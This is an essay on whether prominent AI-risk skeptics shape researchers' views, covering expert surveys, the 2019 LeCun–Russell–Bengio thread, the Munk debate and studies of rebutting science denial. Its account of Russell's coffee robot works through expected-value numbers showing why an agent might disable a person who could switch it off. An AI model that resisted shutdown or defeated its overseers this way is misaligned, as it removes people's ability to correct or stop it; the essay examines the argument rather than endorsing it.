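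The median did not change in 2023, as it should have if a large share of the field had adopted Hinton's and Bengio's view. This is moderate evidence against researchers strongly following famous ones. The later rise could be a delayed response to their warnings, which continued throughout 2024, or equally a response to another year of better models. LeCun and Ng argued the opposite throughout this period and may have offset some of the effect.

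Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people came forward by twelve years, the largest change in the series. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those rounds, and they would have changed many researchers' expectations even if Hinton had stayed at Google and said nothing publicly. Comparing the rounds therefore can't separate the effect of the new models from the effect of the famous people who reacted to them.

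The samples differ too. The questions stayed nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the project went from inviting authors at two venues to inviting them at six. Each round also draws mostly different people, so the surveys cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, keeping 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The people who replied may have been unusually worried, or unusually annoyed by the question.

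Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because their employers now publish less at these venues. This could matter a good deal, since their views may differ from those of academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The two groups see different AI systems at work and talk to different colleagues, and either difference might affect their opinions more than a famous professor does.

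If the survey figures are comparable, most of the growth in researchers' support for AI safety work came before Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings in 2023. In 2016, 47% of surveyed researchers thought that AI safety should have a higher priority than it did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in a similar survey. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. The 2021 survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so LeCun could support such work without changing his views.

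A researcher can also consider extinction possible and rarely think about it. Portfolio describes another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey were divided when asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

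The newest survey is too small to extend the AI Impacts series, and it asked different questions. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. The researchers answered after a summer of widely reported incidents with AI agents.

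### What happens to a field when its star dies

Opinion surveys cannot show what researchers would do if a leading figure stopped standing in their way. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied a more drastic case, the death of a leading figure. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

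For each dead scientist, Azoulay and colleagues collected the papers from the last five years of life on which that person appeared as head of the laboratory. An algorithm then used keywords, titles and abstracts, but not citations or collaborations, to find other papers on the same subject. This produced 3,076 small subfields. They also built 31,142 similar subfields around eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on age, number of co-authors and citations. They then compared the change in publishing after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields.

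After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase at 8.6% on average. In the published article, they reported the same two changes and called the increase marked. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they drew on different earlier work. The economists were surprised that these papers came mostly from scientists in other fields rather than from the star's rivals within the subfield.

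The prospect of challenging a star seems to have been enough to keep outsiders away, and most of the new entry came in fields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Azoulay and colleagues do not think stars had been blocking outsiders through their power over grants and journals. After a star's death, though, close collaborators could keep newcomers out. There are signs that this happened in fields with tight-knit groups or a narrow set of methods, and entry was also weaker where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding and publication.

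This suggests treating a famous skeptic's collaborators differently from researchers who have no tie to him. Collaborators share his projects and probably much of his outlook, so they are the most likely to follow if he changes his mind and the least likely to change theirs if he doesn't. Unattached researchers don't need him to change his mind, and may only need some assurance that work on AI risk will not look foolish to the most important people in their field. There are also far more of them. Before the stars died, their collaborators accounted for only about 11% of the publishing in their subfields.

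The analogy has serious limits. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, but a scientist can enter a field without changing his beliefs. A scientist who changes his mind, unlike one who dies, also stays in the field, and he may discourage his former camp as much as he once discouraged his new one. The collaborators' output may have fallen simply because they had lost a productive partner. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against extending the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as those where research needs so much capital that a few very large teams dominate. Much of today's AI research seems to be organised that way.

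LeCun leads research on world models, not AI safety, so if his prominence deters anyone, it may be people with rival ideas about world models. Safety researchers have their own employers and funders, and his disapproval can hardly stop them from publishing. He is more likely to affect a student who has not yet chosen a topic and wonders what a hiring committee will think of it.

### Planck's principle and the time available

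The title of that study alludes to the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", not because it convinces them. Planck's principle would favor outreach to students, because it implies that the famous skeptics will not matter in the end.

Planck's idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory has not done well in tests on the large changes he probably had in mind. In 1978 Hull, Tessner and Diamond examined whether younger scientists had accepted Darwin's theory of evolution sooner than older ones. Azoulay and colleagues count their study among several that found little support for the idea. They suggest that revolutionary theories are rare and that, once one is established, scientists of any age have a lot to lose by resisting it.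 In ordinary research no discovery settles matters so clearly, so the personal standing of the people involved can affect the outcome more.

The dispute over AI risk seems closer to the ordinary case, because it concerns machines that do not exist yet and no result so far has made either position untenable. A famous skeptic might therefore delay acceptance of the risk for longer than a famous opponent of evolution could delay acceptance of Darwin's theory. This is a reason to try to persuade famous skeptics, but if the skeptics are right, a famous believer might delay acceptance of their view just as long.

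Replacing one generation of researchers with another also takes a long time. The typical respondent in the 2024 survey gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. A professor who is 50 today will be 66 then, and many of the people who now run laboratories and sit on hiring committees would still be in place. Some milestones may come much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. A student who begins a five-year doctorate this autumn will finish after both dates.

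These forecasts could easily be wrong. When AI Impacts asked the same population about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the median date was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks, and the project has no clear explanation for the gap. On that timetable the skeptics of 2026 would be dead, and their students' beliefs would matter far more than what they had said.

A field can also change before anyone dies or retires, as new people join and others lose or leave powerful jobs. Machine learning has recruited heavily for a decade, and someone with no public record on AI risk can now become the chief scientist of a large company. This turnover is fast enough to matter even if advanced AI arrives soon. It favours outreach to people early in their careers, provided they gain influence before the decisions are made.

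### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Famous people may influence what a field appears to believe more than what its members privately believe. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents gave their own views on controversial questions and predicted how the community as a whole would answer. Any gap between the predicted and actual answers shows that respondents misjudged their colleagues' views, whether or not those views about AI were correct.

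Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) could solve real-world problems. They also overestimated support for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, and underestimated how many colleagues valued linguistic theory and work with other disciplines. The community split almost exactly in half on the importance of artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

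Researchers may have overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling partly because its advocates were very loud. These advocates ran the companies with the most impressive demonstrations and gave the most quotable interviews, and researchers with doubts may have taken them for the majority. The survey cannot confirm this because it recorded people's predictions, not whom they had been listening to. These errors show that a technical community can be badly wrong about its own members' views, even on questions they discuss constantly. However, the errors concern research methods, so they do not show that researchers also misjudge their colleagues' opinions on extinction.

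People may keep quiet because they underestimate how many of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose a young researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and would say so at a department meeting if he believed that at least 30% of his colleagues agreed. The 2024 survey suggests that about half of published authors would put the chance at 10% or more. But if he has mostly heard LeCun and Ng on the subject, he may guess that only 15% of his colleagues agree and say nothing. In Watts and Dodds's terms, he compares his 30% threshold with the fraction he perceives. A reliable survey result could lead him to speak up even if nobody, including him, had changed their mind about AI.

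Other researchers may also have followed the lead of Jacob Coxon in September 2026, although he was not famous beforehand. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on Twitter that people building AI privately feared it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts had more than 24 million views within two days (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Better-known figures joined in after them, including Paul Christiano, who spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human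 extinction warning*, 2026).

Coxon, an unknown researcher, spoke first and prominent ones followed, which reverses the order in the two-step flow. The others seem to have been ready to speak and to have needed one example. Hubinger and Turner had worked on AI safety for years, so Coxon can hardly have persuaded them that AI was dangerous. The willingness to say so plainly spread among people who already believed it. A skeptic's students may have no such belief to express.

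### Colleagues who disagree with a skeptic

Researchers who work near a famous skeptic do not always agree with him. Samuel Bowman, who helped run the survey of language researchers, is a professor at New York University, where LeCun also holds a chair. Bowman went on to work on AI alignment at Anthropic. He was an established researcher with his own students and reputation, so his case is better evidence about LeCun's colleagues than about anyone who depended on LeCun for a degree or a job.

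Another example comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a possible slowdown. ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes a comment in which Zhao warned that AI was progressing at a rate "our society might not be ready for" and would create unprecedented risks if left unmanaged. LeCun, who previously held a very similar title at Meta, had opposed the 2023 call for a pause.

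A GitHub user's copy of the signatory list, made on the day the letter appeared, has 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, which again suggests that public statements understate what researchers privately think.

Signing the letter commits a person to less than signing a declaration about extinction would. The text, as given in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, first states that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed, and that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. It then calls for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary. Someone worried mainly about hacking or unemployment could sign it and still find extinction far-fetched.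 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day, so most signatories were not defying their employers.

The 62 signatures from Meta show that opinion there was not uniform despite LeCun's long presence at the company, but they don't show how much influence he had. Many of the signers may never have worked with him or cared what he thought about risk, and without him there might have been 200 signatures, or still 62. It is also unclear how many Meta researchers saw the letter and decided not to sign. Bowman's case has the same weakness, because a colleague who breaks with a famous skeptic attracts more attention than one who quietly agrees with him.

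Estimating how often LeCun's former doctoral students share his view of AI risk would require a complete list of them. Their names are public, as are many of their later jobs and statements. Someone could survey all of them, including those who have never commented on AI risk, and ask the same questions of the former students of a comparable researcher who never took a side.

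## What the recorded debates with skeptics changed

People who take cues from LeCun can easily compare his arguments with his opponents', because he argued about AI risk in a Facebook thread in 2019, on Twitter in April 2023 and onstage in Toronto that June. There is no sign that any of these exchanges changed a participant's mind. A few onlookers said their views had moved, but they already followed the subject closely. The Toronto audience voted before and after the debate, but the second vote had such serious problems that it is of little use as evidence.

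### The Facebook thread

In September 2019 LeCun shared "Don't Fear the Terminator", a *Scientific American* article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued against the idea that AI would seek to dominate people, since intelligence does not produce such a drive by itself. A forum user copied the public thread into a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One commenter objected that power and survival help with almost any goal, and said he had never seen LeCun address this. Stuart Russell gave an example, and Bengio asked LeCun to respond to it.

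Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. He described this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent takes a series of actions, each leading to new situations with fixed probabilities. Russell said the best plan, meaning the one with the highest expected reward, always includes pressing the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere.

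He gave no numbers, but an invented example shows why. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off first. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, its expected score is 0.99. If pressing the button always works and doesn't lower the score, pressing it first raises the expected score to 1. Even if the chance of being switched off were one in a million, going straight for the coffee would score 0.999999, so pressing the button first would still be better. The robot has this incentive even though nobody has given it a survival instinct or any dislike of people.

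LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" whose engineers could build a superintelligent machine and yet leave out the safeguards. He had five reasons:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Competent designers would include safeguards in its objective.
- They would also keep a way of adding new ones when it misbehaved.
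- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop it would win, given similar computing power.

Zador added that attacking people is risky for a robot that is not all-powerful, because they may retaliate. We can use the same invented numbers to see what a safeguard or a risk of retaliation would change.

| What the robot does first | Added assumption | Expected score |
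|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it goes straight for the coffee | None | 0.99 |
| Disables the person | None | 1.00 |
| Disables the person | The designers subtract 0.02 for doing so | 0.98 |
| Disables the person | There is a 5% chance that others stop the robot in revenge | 0.95 |
| Locks the door so that the person cannot reach the switch | The designers did not think of the door | 1.00 |

If *p* is the chance that the person switches the robot off, *r* the chance that others retaliate in time and *c* the penalty, the robot disables the person whenever *r* + *c* is less than *p*. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if *r* and *c* are both zero, and a modest penalty is enough to protect the person. But the penalty does nothing about the door. Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, made the general point in the thread that there are too many caveats to write each one into the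 objective. Zador suggested that a truly omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

The example disproves the claim that a machine will protect itself only if someone builds in the instinct, but it does not show how likely real developers are to leave a dangerous option unpenalised, which was what LeCun and Zador mostly disputed. Zador compared the murderous plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct answer that hardly anyone would reach. Russell replied to such objections by defending the mathematics, which LeCun had not really challenged. He was more persuasive about real objectives, pointing out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks because that was the wrong goal for a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought this unremarkable, since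 the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

Bengio kept summarising the two positions and asking where they still disagreed. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk when humanity was at stake. Zador agreed with much of this and said that aligning AI with human values was important and unsolved. LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design and that people must be able to change them, because nobody can foresee every consequence. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system with an unchangeable objective and enough power to threaten humanity. That is a much narrower disagreement than the one in his article, although he may have held the same view all along.

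The participants then left several of the most relevant points unanswered. Bengio had asked what would happen if an AI system could foil people's attempts to set its objective. The coffee robot would have a reason to do so, because a new objective might stop it from delivering the coffee. LeCun proposed using an equally powerful AI to set the objective, much as one neural network judges the output of another in a generative adversarial network. Bengio, who helped invent that method, replied that such judges tend to be biased and work badly as a fixed target, and LeCun did not respond.

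Russell left gaps as well. He joked that the National Rifle Association would approve of defensive AI, but never explained what was wrong with it. When LeCun claimed that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such", Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change, and LeCun did not address the example. The transcript ends with Bengio warning that more capable agents will more easily exploit a badly written objective and will do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react. LeCun planned to correct problems as they appeared, so he needed an answer to this warning.

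Alex Turner, one of the researchers who backed Coxon's warning in 2026, was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically when the thread appeared. More than a year later, he wrote that he didn't think anyone had significantly changed their mind. He also found the discussion confused, and thought the participants should have asked how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given a particular environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective.

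Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the thread might still be useful. He said it would help people who knew the field understand why researchers were not converging on safety, and help newcomers see where the field's leaders stood. Turner accepted that it recorded what famous researchers believed in 2019, but feared it would disorient newcomers.

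At least one reader, who was already concerned about AI, did say the thread had moved them towards thinking that developers would notice obvious alignment problems, so most of the danger would come from subtle ones. This reader seems to have given LeCun's side some credit. Another reader matched LeCun's five reasons to existing lines of safety research, such as limiting an AI to narrow tasks or making it accept correction, and complained that he was discouraging people from doing that work. These are modest results, but both readers came away with a more precise idea of the disagreement.

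Bengio later changed his position more than any other participant, but nothing connects the change to this thread. He credits a draft of Russell's book and, above all, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2019 he already found it hard to deny that a future AI might escape human control, and he liked Russell's idea of building machines that are uncertain about their objectives. He also thought such machines were "not for tomorrow" and sympathised with LeCun's dislike of Terminator stories. This matches his 2023 description of his earlier views, which makes that account somewhat more credible.

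### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter

The exchange of April 2023 was shorter and ruder. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it irresponsible to talk about smarter-than-human AI as an existential threat. He argued that societies already control superhuman entities, namely corporations, through law. Yudkowsky replied that people's intelligence does not add up the way their physical force does. All of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender, but together they might not surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. LeCun accused him of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky answered that Facebook had contributed to a great deal of teenage depression.

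LeCun had also compared AI to corporations in the Facebook thread. Russell had replied that fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming and outwitted everyone who tried to stop them. Three and a half years later, in 2023, the counterexample was the East India Company, which raised armies and took over a large part of the world, but the argument had otherwise changed little.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the tweets and called LeCun's position obvious nonsense, argued in bad faith. He said he was writing about it only because of LeCun's job, and pledged not to cover LeCun again unless LeCun substantially changed his views or LeCun's actions became far more important. LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he still had no worries about extinction, so his views give Mowshowitz no reason to resume covering him.

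Mowshowitz's pledge is a sensible way for a writer to ration attention, because it allows for new information and for a skeptic who gains power over what gets built. But it is poor evidence about whether LeCun can be persuaded, because Mowshowitz was a hostile observer and the exchange he had watched was hardly an attempt at persuasion.

Some of his readers were more charitable to LeCun. One doubted that LeCun had ever claimed the threat was zero. This reader thought LeCun expected people to see trouble coming and stop, so the experts should have discussed how much warning there would be and whether a company like Meta would reliably act on it. Another noted that LeCun had a rough design for human-level AI that included safety, and that he approached the subject much as an aircraft engineer would. Both descriptions are clearer than anything the two men said to each other. Both readers had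 read widely about AI, and neither said the exchange had changed their mind.

LeCun may not have been trying to persuade Yudkowsky either. The journalist Tom Chivers had complained that LeCun kept attacking a claim that safety researchers do not make, that AI will want power because humans do. A forum writer suggested that LeCun did this on purpose, because many members of the public believe the claim and they far outnumber safety researchers. A commenter replied that the argument is still a straw man when LeCun directs it at Yudkowsky personally.

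In 2026 the writer added that the popular belief had proved more accurate than people expected, because language models pick up human-like traits from the human writing they are trained on. If so, neither LeCun nor his critics can dismiss the belief as easily as they once did.

On this account, both men were arguing for the benefit of onlookers, and the exchange worked for whichever of them won over more readers. Nobody seems to have measured that. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* gives some indication of what LeCun thought was at stake. It describes how he and the AI researcher François Chollet reacted to messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. One member reported months of grief, and another had trouble sleeping and eating. The messages show that warnings of extinction can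 affect some people severely, but not how common such distress is or whether the warnings are wrong.

### The Munk Debate

In the third exchange, on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in a sold-out concert hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Each speaker had six minutes to open, followed by rebuttals, about forty minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

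*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), by Karl von Wendt, recounts what each debater argued. Bengio said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about how soon superhuman AI might arrive. Tegmark thought the risk was above 10%. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was coming, but thought the danger was comparable to that of an asteroid strike because engineers would make the systems docile. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. She called the fears ungrounded speculation and said they distracted from the harm AI was already doing.

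The debates provide no example of a speaker being persuaded. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records that Mitchell debated Russell on a similar motion in February 2021, and she took the same side in the Toronto debate more than two years later. The Hub published interviews with all four speakers conducted before the Toronto debate. The vote could measure only the audience's views, but asking the speakers the same interview questions a few months after the debate would directly test whether any of them had changed their mind.

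Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The first figures after the debate were 61% for the motion and 39% against, which the organisers later corrected to 64% and 36%.

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three percentage points and declares LeCun and Mitchell the winners. A commenter on von Wendt's account passed on the corrected totals and put their gain at four points. Both figures are possible because the percentages are rounded, and the unrounded difference could be anything from two to four points.

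A short notice from Munk Debates (2023) goes further and states that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the vote shows only the net change. If 1,000 people voted both times, the totals would fit 30 people switching to oppose the motion and nobody switching to support it. They would fit equally well if 200 had switched to oppose it and 170 to support it, in which case 370 people changed sides. At most, 690 people could have changed sides, with 360 supporters switching to oppose the motion and all 330 original opponents switching to support it. Others may have become more or less confident without changing their vote.

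Another problem is that nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email ballot. Suppose no one in the hall changed their mind, but 50% of those who supported the motion answered the email and 57% of those who opposed it did. The result would be 335 votes to 188, or 64% to 36%. So the whole swing could be explained by LeCun and Mitchell's supporters being slightly more likely to answer. If they were less likely to answer, the real swing towards them was larger than three points.

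If 300 people had replied and they were a random sample of the hall, chance alone could have shifted the result by about five points in either direction. The first published result and the corrected one differ by three points, as much as the swing itself. Von Wendt also counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie.

The vote does make a very large effect unlikely. If the debate had raised support for the motion by ten points, to 77%, supporters would have had to answer the email at only about half the rate of opponents to produce the published result. That is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it. The safest reading is that Bengio and Tegmark did not win over the audience and that most of those who voted still agreed with them. We can't tell from the vote whether they lost support, or how the debate affected people who watched the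 recording or machine learning researchers, who may not resemble the people who bought tickets.

### Explanations for a swing that may not exist

Von Wendt, who shares Bengio and Tegmark's fears, had expected them to win easily. He thought laypeople had found them hard to follow, while everyone was familiar with Mitchell's point that people have always feared new technology. He also suspected that the choice of speakers had helped LeCun. Bengio and Tegmark agreed about almost everything, but Mitchell was far more dismissive than LeCun, which may have made LeCun look moderate. Von Wendt suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, so that Bengio would seem moderate instead. He called this speculative, and it could backfire if the more extreme speaker alienates the audience.

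People less sympathetic to Bengio and Tegmark had a simpler explanation, that the pair's arguments were weak. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complain that Tegmark never credibly explained how AI would cause extinction and that the panel's arguments were generally too speculative. A commenter on von Wendt's account accused Tegmark of appealing to authority and shifting the burden of proof.

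Another commenter thought that the content of the arguments might hardly have mattered. Many people in the hall had probably started with a general suspicion of powerful new technology. After hearing two pairs of intelligent people disagree, they may have decided that the question was complicated, moving the vote towards an even split. Because support for the motion began well above 50%, this would produce a small shift towards the skeptics. Researchers could test this explanation in an experiment more easily than the others.

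The motion was another difficulty, and *Munk Debate on AI* would have preferred one about slowing AI research down. It pointed out that Tegmark claimed only that the risk was not zero, while LeCun called it negligible, so someone who put the risk at one in a million could have agreed with both and voted either way. It also defended LeCun's plan to make AI safe step by step as possibly the most realistic available. During the debate, Bengio had told LeCun that proposing solutions meant admitting there was a problem.

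Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, made a similar observation in a longer analysis. He compared the dispute to a disagreement about fires, which rarely spread through whole cities because cities have fire departments. One person may conclude from this that fire doesn't threaten the city, and another that it does and so the city needs a fire department. LeCun denied that AI posed an existential risk because he expected people to deal with the problem, whereas Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would deal with it.

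Byrnes counted four more ways the speakers had talked past each other. They switched to how soon dangerous AI would arrive, or whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. They used tone to suggest which side was respectable. They argued about policy as though anyone who believed in the risk had to favour drastic laws. Mitchell also argued about whether the subject deserved attention when other problems were more urgent. An onlooker who agreed with LeCun on policy and with Bengio on the danger would have had only one vote to express both opinions.

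He then described how he would try to persuade each skeptic. He believed that LeCun's confidence rested on a specific plan for making human-level AI obedient, so he would try to show that the plan had a technical flaw. He would begin by asking Mitchell whether anyone should be 99% sure that an advance in AI is more than thirty years away. Both approaches would need a long conversation with a willing skeptic. On a stage, LeCun would have had to defend his plan in a few minutes before an audience that could not judge it.

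In his table of the speakers' positions, von Wendt originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was a probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. If a sympathetic onlooker writing a careful account misunderstood such a central number, many people in the hall probably did too.

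The debate did change the views of the commenter who had accused Tegmark of poor arguments. They thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but said they had updated towards Bengio, mostly because they already knew and agreed with what the skeptics said. They thought Bengio had made a few good points, including that language models had improved faster than most people expected, which left less time to adapt. The same commenter said von Wendt's post had lowered their opinion of the forum where it appeared, which they called an echo chamber. Von Wendt remained convinced that the risk was serious, but watching the debate had improved his impression of LeCun.

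## What experiments show about audiences that watch experts disagree

Researchers have studied onlookers more carefully than the organisers of the Toronto debate did, mostly using disputes about vaccines, economics or genetically modified food. In their experiments, speakers who rejected established science influenced audiences most when nobody answered them. Hearing one expert from each side made audiences think experts were more divided than they were. Speakers gained little credibility from having changed sides. These topics have a clearer expert consensus than AI risk does, so only some of the results carry over.

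### Answering a skeptic in public

In 2019 Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch of the University of Erfurt published six online experiments, with a total of 1,773 participants, on how audiences respond to people who deny established science. Five concerned vaccination and one concerned climate change. In the first, German students listened to a radio show. The others used written discussions and more varied German or American samples.

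In one of the vaccination discussions, a denier named Mr Miller says that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that is not 100% safe. Some participants heard or read only the denier. The rest also got a reply from an advocate for science. The advocate gave facts about the topic, such as the vaccine's safety record, exposed the denier's technique, here by pointing out that no medical product can be 100% safe, or did both. Participants reported their attitude and intentions before and after the discussion.

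The table gives the combined results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Positive numbers favour the scientific position. Each of the last two rows compares everyone who got one kind of reply with everyone who did not, including people who got the other kind.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
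| An advocate replied, compared with no advocate | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| The reply gave facts, compared with no facts | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| The reply exposed the technique, compared with no exposure | +0.31 | +0.31 |

Schmid and Betsch found no clear advantage in combining the two kinds of reply, and no sign that replying backfired, even among American conservatives or people who distrusted vaccines. Those groups, which the denier influenced most, also benefited most from a reply, although these subgroup results were exploratory.

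An advocate's reply to a denier usually reduced the damage but didn't undo it. In five of the six experiments, people tended to favour the scientific position less after the discussion than before it, even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend that advocates take part if the denier will speak anyway, but would prefer that they refuse if that would cancel the event.

The experiments measured opinions immediately after the exchange, so the effects may not have lasted. The advocate also had an easier task than anyone debating LeCun would have, because the denier spoke first and could not answer the advocate's reply.

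*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes three later laboratory experiments that turned the vaccination scenario into a mock television discussion. The experimenters deliberately did not recruit science deniers because they assumed, without testing it, that deniers would be less willing to change their minds than the general public. The experiments therefore concern the discussion's effect on a general audience and cannot show whether a skeptic would be persuaded.

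Tone may matter less to onlookers than critics of rude debates expect. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* is about arguments on social media, and its title states the main finding. If this holds for AI, LeCun and Yudkowsky may not have lost many readers by insulting each other on Twitter, though the insults could still have made them less willing to listen to each other.

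### What an audience infers about other experts

Debates usually give each side the same number of speakers. False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported among experts when they are not. Journalists can try to avoid it by telling the audience how many experts overall support each side. Koehler (2016) found in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that this does not fully solve the problem.

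In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw how a panel of leading economists had responded to one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two. For instance, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

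Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement on the two statements with a strong consensus, and were less likely to say that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the divisive statements, the comments barely changed perceived agreement. This difference between the two kinds of statement explained only about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Still, everyone had the exact percentages on the same screen, which should have left little room for misunderstanding.

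Koehler also ran three experiments on film reviews, with nearly 800 participants before exclusions. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review and estimated its overall score. When they also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, they distinguished less sharply between films critics liked and films critics disagreed about. The effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations and was largest when participants had to rate every excerpt.

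In the third film experiment, participants also rated how much the critics had agreed across all ten films. The average rating was 3.63 among people who saw only the counts, 2.53 among those who also read the two extreme reviews, and 4.48 among those who saw the counts and read two typical reviews. Quoting different pairs of critics could therefore make the critics seem more united or more divided, even though everyone had the counts.

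These experiments measured what people thought the experts believed, and someone can misjudge what experts believe without changing their own opinion. The participants had no particular stake in the questions and read a sentence or two from each expert. Koehler suggested that a video of two experts debating might distort perceptions more, but he did not test this.

Later research supports the basic finding for climate change. Northwestern University (2022) reported that coverage giving both sides can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. It is less clear that correcting this impression changes what people believe about the climate itself. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites one experiment in which messages about the consensus did not influence beliefs about climate change and another in which they did not affect support for climate policy. The article cites these experiments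 while criticising a more optimistic study, and it does not claim to weigh all the evidence. Still, these experiments are a reason not to assume that onlookers adopt whatever view they think most experts hold.

### Whether a convert is more persuasive

A famous skeptic would suffer for changing sides, so onlookers might take the change as a sign of sincerity. Researchers call this a costly signal. A convert may also give a better argument, because he can explain what was wrong with his old view.

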